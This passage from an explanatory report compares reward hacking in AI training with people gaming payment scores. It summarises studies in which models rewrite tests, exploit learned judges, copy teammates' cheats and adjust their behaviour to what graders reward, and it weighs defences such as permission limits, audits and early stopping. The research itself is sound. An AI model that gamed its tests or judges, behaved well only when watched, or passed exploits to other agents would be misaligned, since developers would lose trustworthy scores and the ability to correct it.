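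In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but usually gained nothing, because their own code could not pass the new tests either. They then mostly wrote honest solutions until about step 25. Honest solutions rarely worked on these hard problems, and the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time removing any real check. Both models showed the same pattern across five random starting points. A developer who looked only at steps 10 to 25 might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

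Wu and Tang found that models' return to hacking depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, hacking returned sooner. On easier problems, one of the two models never resumed hacking. Hard problems also encouraged hacking in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, although there the policy was fooling a learned judge.

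The researchers then tried penalties. Without a penalty, the larger model rewrote the tests in 99.9% of cases by the end. A penalty based on whether another language model classified an answer as cheating reduced this to 31.6%. Their own method, which lowers the reward when the model's internal activity resembles a pattern associated with taking shortcuts, reduced it to 24.9%. Both figures are far above the 2.5% for a model that could not overwrite the tests during training. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is usually simpler, and say they left the tests editable to study the behaviour.

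In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested such restrictions on 13 finished models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models worked through tasks such as searching logs or speeding up code, in an environment where they could also find stray answer files or edit the measurements. Thaman then removed access to unnecessary files, protected the tests and checked each step more strictly. The share of attempts with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

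That is a large improvement for a defence that takes little effort, though the remaining 0.8% shows that some exploits still worked. But the models were not learning from their scores during the test, so none of them had thousands of attempts to search for a new weakness. In a separate comparison, Thaman made the tasks harder without adding new shortcuts, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had never used an exploit on the standard tasks did so in 1.2% and 1.8% of attempts on the harder ones, though either increase alone is small enough that it could be due to chance.

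### Limits on drift and early stopping

Developers can also limit drift, usually by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. In the 2022 experiments, this did not improve true quality for a given amount of drift. The penalty only made the policy settle at less drift, much as stopping training sooner would have. The researchers warned that other settings might give a different result.

In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty lowered helpfulness by about nine points, because it discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. It does not fix the judge's flaws, and more than half of the increase in test gaming and giving in to users remained. Lyu and colleagues used no drift penalty, so their runs do not show how much one would have delayed the first exploit.

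Stopping early requires a sign that quality has peaked, which the judge's own score doesn't provide. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training score was highest at or very near the end, even where the checking models' scores had peaked long before. They propose a signal that needs no other judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As training improves the policy, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. With the weak judge, they stopped converging or moved apart again around the middle of training. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the best result according to the checking models.

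Stopping at that point prevents later hacking, but it does not undo what the policy has already learned. With the weak judge in medicine, a large share of the new credit was already undeserved at the first check, when overall quality was still improving.

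## Whether evidence about people applies to AI training

The leader of the Methbot scheme found an ad-fraud filter that missed his traffic 14 months after writing that he planned to study such filters. Some of Lyu and colleagues' policies began exploiting a learned judge after about an hour of training. If the same process lies behind both, AI developers can learn a lot from decades of payment records and fraud cases. The argument for that has two premises:

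1. Participants game a scorer that makes errors within their reach, once they find an error and gain something by exploiting it.
2. A policy in training finds the errors of a learned judge and gains reward by exploiting them.

It would follow that learned judges will face what paid scorers have faced.

### People who keep to the rules and policies that miss the flaw

The claim about participants is truer of large groups than of individuals. Kenyan phone users who could read the payment formula still left a lot of money unclaimed. Many people also follow a rule that costs them money. In *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light while their earnings fell with time. The stated rule was to wait for green, which cost them about half of what they could earn. Nobody enforced the rule and breaking it hurt no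 one, yet 55% to 70% of people waited. A payment scheme can still lose a lot of money among people like these, because a few determined cheats are enough to cause the loss.

The record of paid scorers also overrepresents gaming, because court files exist only where somebody cheated and somebody else noticed. The fraud cases show how gaming works, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens. The Medicare and Colombian records are better for that because they also cover honest participants.

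The claim about policies is sometimes false. Lyu and colleagues trained one policy against a judge known to accept certain kinds of worthless answers, without planting any such answers. The policy wrote only five of them in 76,800 attempts and never began to exploit the judge. Huang and colleagues' larger policy did learn to exploit the same judge with gibberish, in a longer run. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a similar difference between two models that could alter the files used to check their work. The smaller model learned to alter them from reinforcement learning alone. The larger one needed fine-tuning that introduced the trick, but then used it in up to about 96% of cases.

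So the argument supports the conditional forecast that a judge will be gamed if the policy happens to find its errors. To predict how quickly gaming will happen, or which defences will hold, we also need policies to resemble people in other ways.

### Many attempts, all by one participant

In a short run of 76,800 attempts, an answer that a policy writes once in 10,000 tries will turn up about eight times. One that it writes once in a million tries has only about a 7% chance of turning up at all, and a single reward would rarely be enough to reinforce it, since exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' runs took off after hundreds of rewards. A person can learn to exploit a score from much less experience. By one account, a story about a bird in a rain gauge was enough for the rancher Ed Dean Jagers.

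Because training involves so many attempts, common flaws are more dangerous there than in the human record, and very unusual flaws are less dangerous. The unusual flaws may become more dangerous as models improve, because a model that reasons about its grader might work out a trick instead of finding it by chance. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as capabilities training continued.

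The cost of changing behaviour also works differently in AI training. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, people shift a behaviour by its weight in the score divided by the cost of changing it. A policy has no such cost for writing a worthless answer, but is held back by how rarely it writes one to begin with. A penalty on drift from the original policy makes that rarity act somewhat like a cost. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one worthless answer has an original probability of one in a million and scores a point more than every other answer. Under the best policy, it makes up about 2% of all answers at λ = 0.1 and 99.8% at λ = 0.05. A real run may never reach that optimum, because the policy may never write the worthless answer during training.

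Training also has only one participant. A fraudster who finds a trick can keep it secret or sell it, but a training update changes the model that writes every later answer.

### Fines that nobody has paid yet

People can foresee a penalty. Under Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's condition for deterrence, a small chance of a large loss deters as well as a large chance of a small one, and it can deter someone who has never been caught. Ordinary training acts only on answers that the policy has produced and the judge has scored, so it has no direct counterpart to an announced fine.

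A developer could audit some answers and replace the reward of any cheat with a fine, but under GRPO, the training method described earlier, a bigger fine may not help. Suppose a policy gives one worthless answer to a hard problem and seven honest ones that fail. If the judge accepts the worthless answer, its advantage is +2.47. If an audit catches it, it has the only low score in the group and its advantage is −2.47, however large the fine, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores and a bigger fine widens the spread in proportion. If audits catch a share *p* of such answers, the average push is

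2.47 × (1 − 2*p*).

This is negative only when audits catch more than half of them. Rare checks with harsh penalties are a cheap way for a firm to police people, but they would fail here. A larger fine would still have an effect under a training method that doesn't rescale the scores.

Some models seem to anticipate what a grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training, all before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders preferred one coding style and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in the copies' behavior showed how far the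 model followed the grader, and it tended to grow as training went on. In a late version, honesty also depended heavily on whether the model believed that graders rewarded it.

A policy like that might respond to an announced penalty, as a person would. It might also behave well only when it predicts that somebody will check.

Trained models react to threats of fines, though erratically. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models chose a supplier under a rule that required a certified one. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Gemini 3 Flash complied 100% of the time when the prompt mentioned no fine, 34% when it mentioned an unlikely fine of $2,400, and 100% when it mentioned a likely fine of $7,200. Several other models always complied. In Gächter and colleagues' experiments with people, a 10% chance of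 losing all earnings barely changed compliance, and a 90% chance raised it from 62% to 78%.

Instructions have even less effect when reward favors disobeying them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on coding problems with prompts that ranged from requesting cheating to forbidding it. Forbidding cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

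### Control over the participant

Platforms can ban a cheat, but the cheat may open another account, and prosecutors may bring charges only years later. A developer can discard the policy, return to an earlier copy and train again with a better judge, whereas a lender could not go back to 2005 and make its loans again using a different credit score. This is a large advantage, but only if the developer notices the problem. The judge's score won't show it, because that score keeps rising while quality falls.

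The developer also chooses the model's starting habits, as Lyu and colleagues did with their fine-tuning data, but this control is incomplete. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which cheating returned during reinforcement learning even though it made up only about 1% of the fine-tuning examples. Hu and colleagues gave four models documents explaining how code-testing software works, then trained them with prompts that never mentioned cheating. All four learned to exploit the software. A coding model could pick up similar facts from ordinary documentation, which a developer can hardly leave out.

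Access to ground truth varies more in AI training than in lending. A lender waits months or years to see a default. When a maths problem has a known answer, a developer can check the judge immediately and throughout training. For medical advice or a research plan, the developer may never find out whether the judge was right. Medicare is a closer comparison for such work, because officials there have had to infer the size of the problem from averages and have struggled to correct it.

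### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists explain why people paid by a formula do the wrong thing by pointing to gaps in their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract that fails to cover every situation. Contracts have gaps because nobody can think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't verify. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, since designers overlook side effects, careful design is expensive, and some goals are too hard to turn into a workable reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

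One result borrowed from Holmström and Milgrom concerns workers who have several tasks, only some of which can be measured. Paying teachers by test scores draws effort away from creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. For training a policy, this suggests rewarding an easily measured quality less than the measurements would justify, or leaving it out of the reward. This fits the case of Mahmoud and colleagues' policy, which learned to pad its answers when trained with a medical rubric. The result assumes only that a participant shifts towards whatever earns more, so it doesn't depend on human psychology.

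In their main example, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path, while a human mover with the same contract will walk around it because of the courts, reputation and guilt. Medicare insurers and Colombian officials gamed their scores even with laws and norms to restrain them, so on this view the evidence about people understates the problem for AI, which lacks those restraints.

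That point was stronger in 2018 than it is now, because language models learn a great deal about human norms from text. Several of Okamoto and colleagues' models followed the purchasing rule without any threat, but Hu and colleagues' results suggest that training can weaken this restraint.

A developer can change an AI system's reward more easily than officials can change a formula for insurers, who can sue, as Humana did over Medicare's audit rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do consider future systems that might resist such a change and need an incentive to accept a new goal. Their account is more an analogy than a tested model, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes it as mostly a conceptual framework.

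### Goodhart effects with and without an opponent

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures behind Goodhart's law into four types, and only one of them needs another party with its own goals.

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches unusual cases where the old link between score and quality breaks down. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
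- **Causal:** the person using the measure changes what it depends on. A teacher who trains pupils in test-taking weakens the link between their scores on different tests.
- **Adversarial:** someone with other goals takes advantage of the measure.

Most of the evidence about scores that settle payments involves people gaming them deliberately, such as the Colombian mayors who wanted votes and the Colorado ranchers who wanted insurance money. But a policy can start producing gibberish without any intent, through an extremal effect that selection alone can cause. The judge was trained on ordinary answers, and as the policy drifts to answers unlike them, training reinforces whatever the judge happens to accept.

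The forecast that policies will exploit flawed judges doesn't depend on policies being like people. When a developer blocks one exploit and a new one appears, it looks like a cunning response, but continued selection is enough to produce it. Predictions about deterrence or collusion do depend on the similarity to people, because they involve motives.

The boundary between the types is not sharp. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a commentary on an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The later o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested, which changed their behaviour to suit the grader, already fit the adversarial category better than a policy that has drifted into gibberish does.

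### AI agents that see a teammate cheat

Cheating among people often spreads by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether it also spreads among AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in several steps. The paper reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

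Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could also read a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Live teams are a slightly unfair test because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file and varied their number. The table compares the results with those of Gächter and colleagues, who showed people the recorded moves of others at the traffic light.

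| Participants | Broke the rule with no rule-breaker in view | With one in view | With several in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| People | 23% | about 31% | 45% |

("Several" means three accepted cheats for the models and six out of six peers for people.)

GPT-5.6 Luna's 44% cheating rate is far above the 7% for agents working alone, apparently because one sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid told single agents the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no example to copy.

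The models reacted much more strongly than people did, but a difference between the tasks exaggerates the gap. People already know how to jump a red light, so seeing someone else do it only sets a bad example. The agents faced a test that no honest solution could pass, and a teammate's cheat also showed them working code for passing it.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the code cheated too. When a line was added stating that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if no cheat had yet been accepted, compared with 82% if the warning came after an acceptance.

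Good examples influence people less than bad ones do. Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, found that participants cheated more after seeing dishonest peers but no less after seeing honest ones. Pascual-Ezama, Dunfield and colleagues (2015), in *Peer Effects in Unethical Behavior*, found that merely suspecting a peer of dishonesty had no effect. They also found that participants cheated less when they worked in the same room as others, but an agent reading a file has no colleague watching it.

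The habit of cheating did not always last. When a second problem followed in the same conversation, agents that Vaid had shown an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the others. But in networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from one planted cheat to 30% of agents on the first problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second.

There are good reasons not to treat 94% as a general rate. Sessions of a single model made up 16,129 of the agents, which is closer to asking one person the same question many times than to asking many people. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues found a different ranking of developers. Given ten examples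 of one kind of cheat to learn from, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

Google DeepMind ran a study without planting a cheat. According to Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working on 71 open maths problems when one discovered a flaw in the checking system. The exploit spread through a shared library of accepted proofs, and other agents objected. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the group had falsely "solved" all 34 remaining problems within 90 minutes of starting. The 14% is a share of all the agents, whereas Vaid's 94% is a share of only those that saw an accepted cheat.

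Vaid's agents were not being trained; their weights stayed fixed, and they received no reward for passing. The experiments are therefore evidence about how finished models behave when they are scored. They bear on training mainly if cheating work that the scorer accepted ends up in a later model's training data. Vaid regards the lasting effect of that as an open question.

### Lessons that carry over

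Lessons that depend only on selection should apply to trained policies as well as people. A scorer's accuracy on honest work is little guide to its accuracy on work meant to game it, as was true of e-rater and the learned judges. Closing one loophole tends to shift the gaming to another. Features that are easy to fake should get less weight than data from honest work would justify. Protecting the scorer's input is as important when a policy can edit its own tests as when a farmer can reach a rain gauge.

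Secrecy works less well in AI training than it does with people. Google can refuse to tell a suspected robot which clicks it rejected, but a developer can hide only the judge's workings from the policy, not its verdicts, because the policy learns from them. AI training has no counterpart to prosecution, and at best an unreliable one to rare, harsh penalties. The timing in the human records is also no guide to timing in training, because a delay of 14 months mostly reflects how seldom people tried and how little they learned each time.

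Developers can also test a model before they start rewarding it, a defence that no lender or insurer had. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% of what it would write in a training run. That was enough to find every known kind of worthless answer that could become the first exploit, but it would not reveal a kind that nobody had thought to look for.
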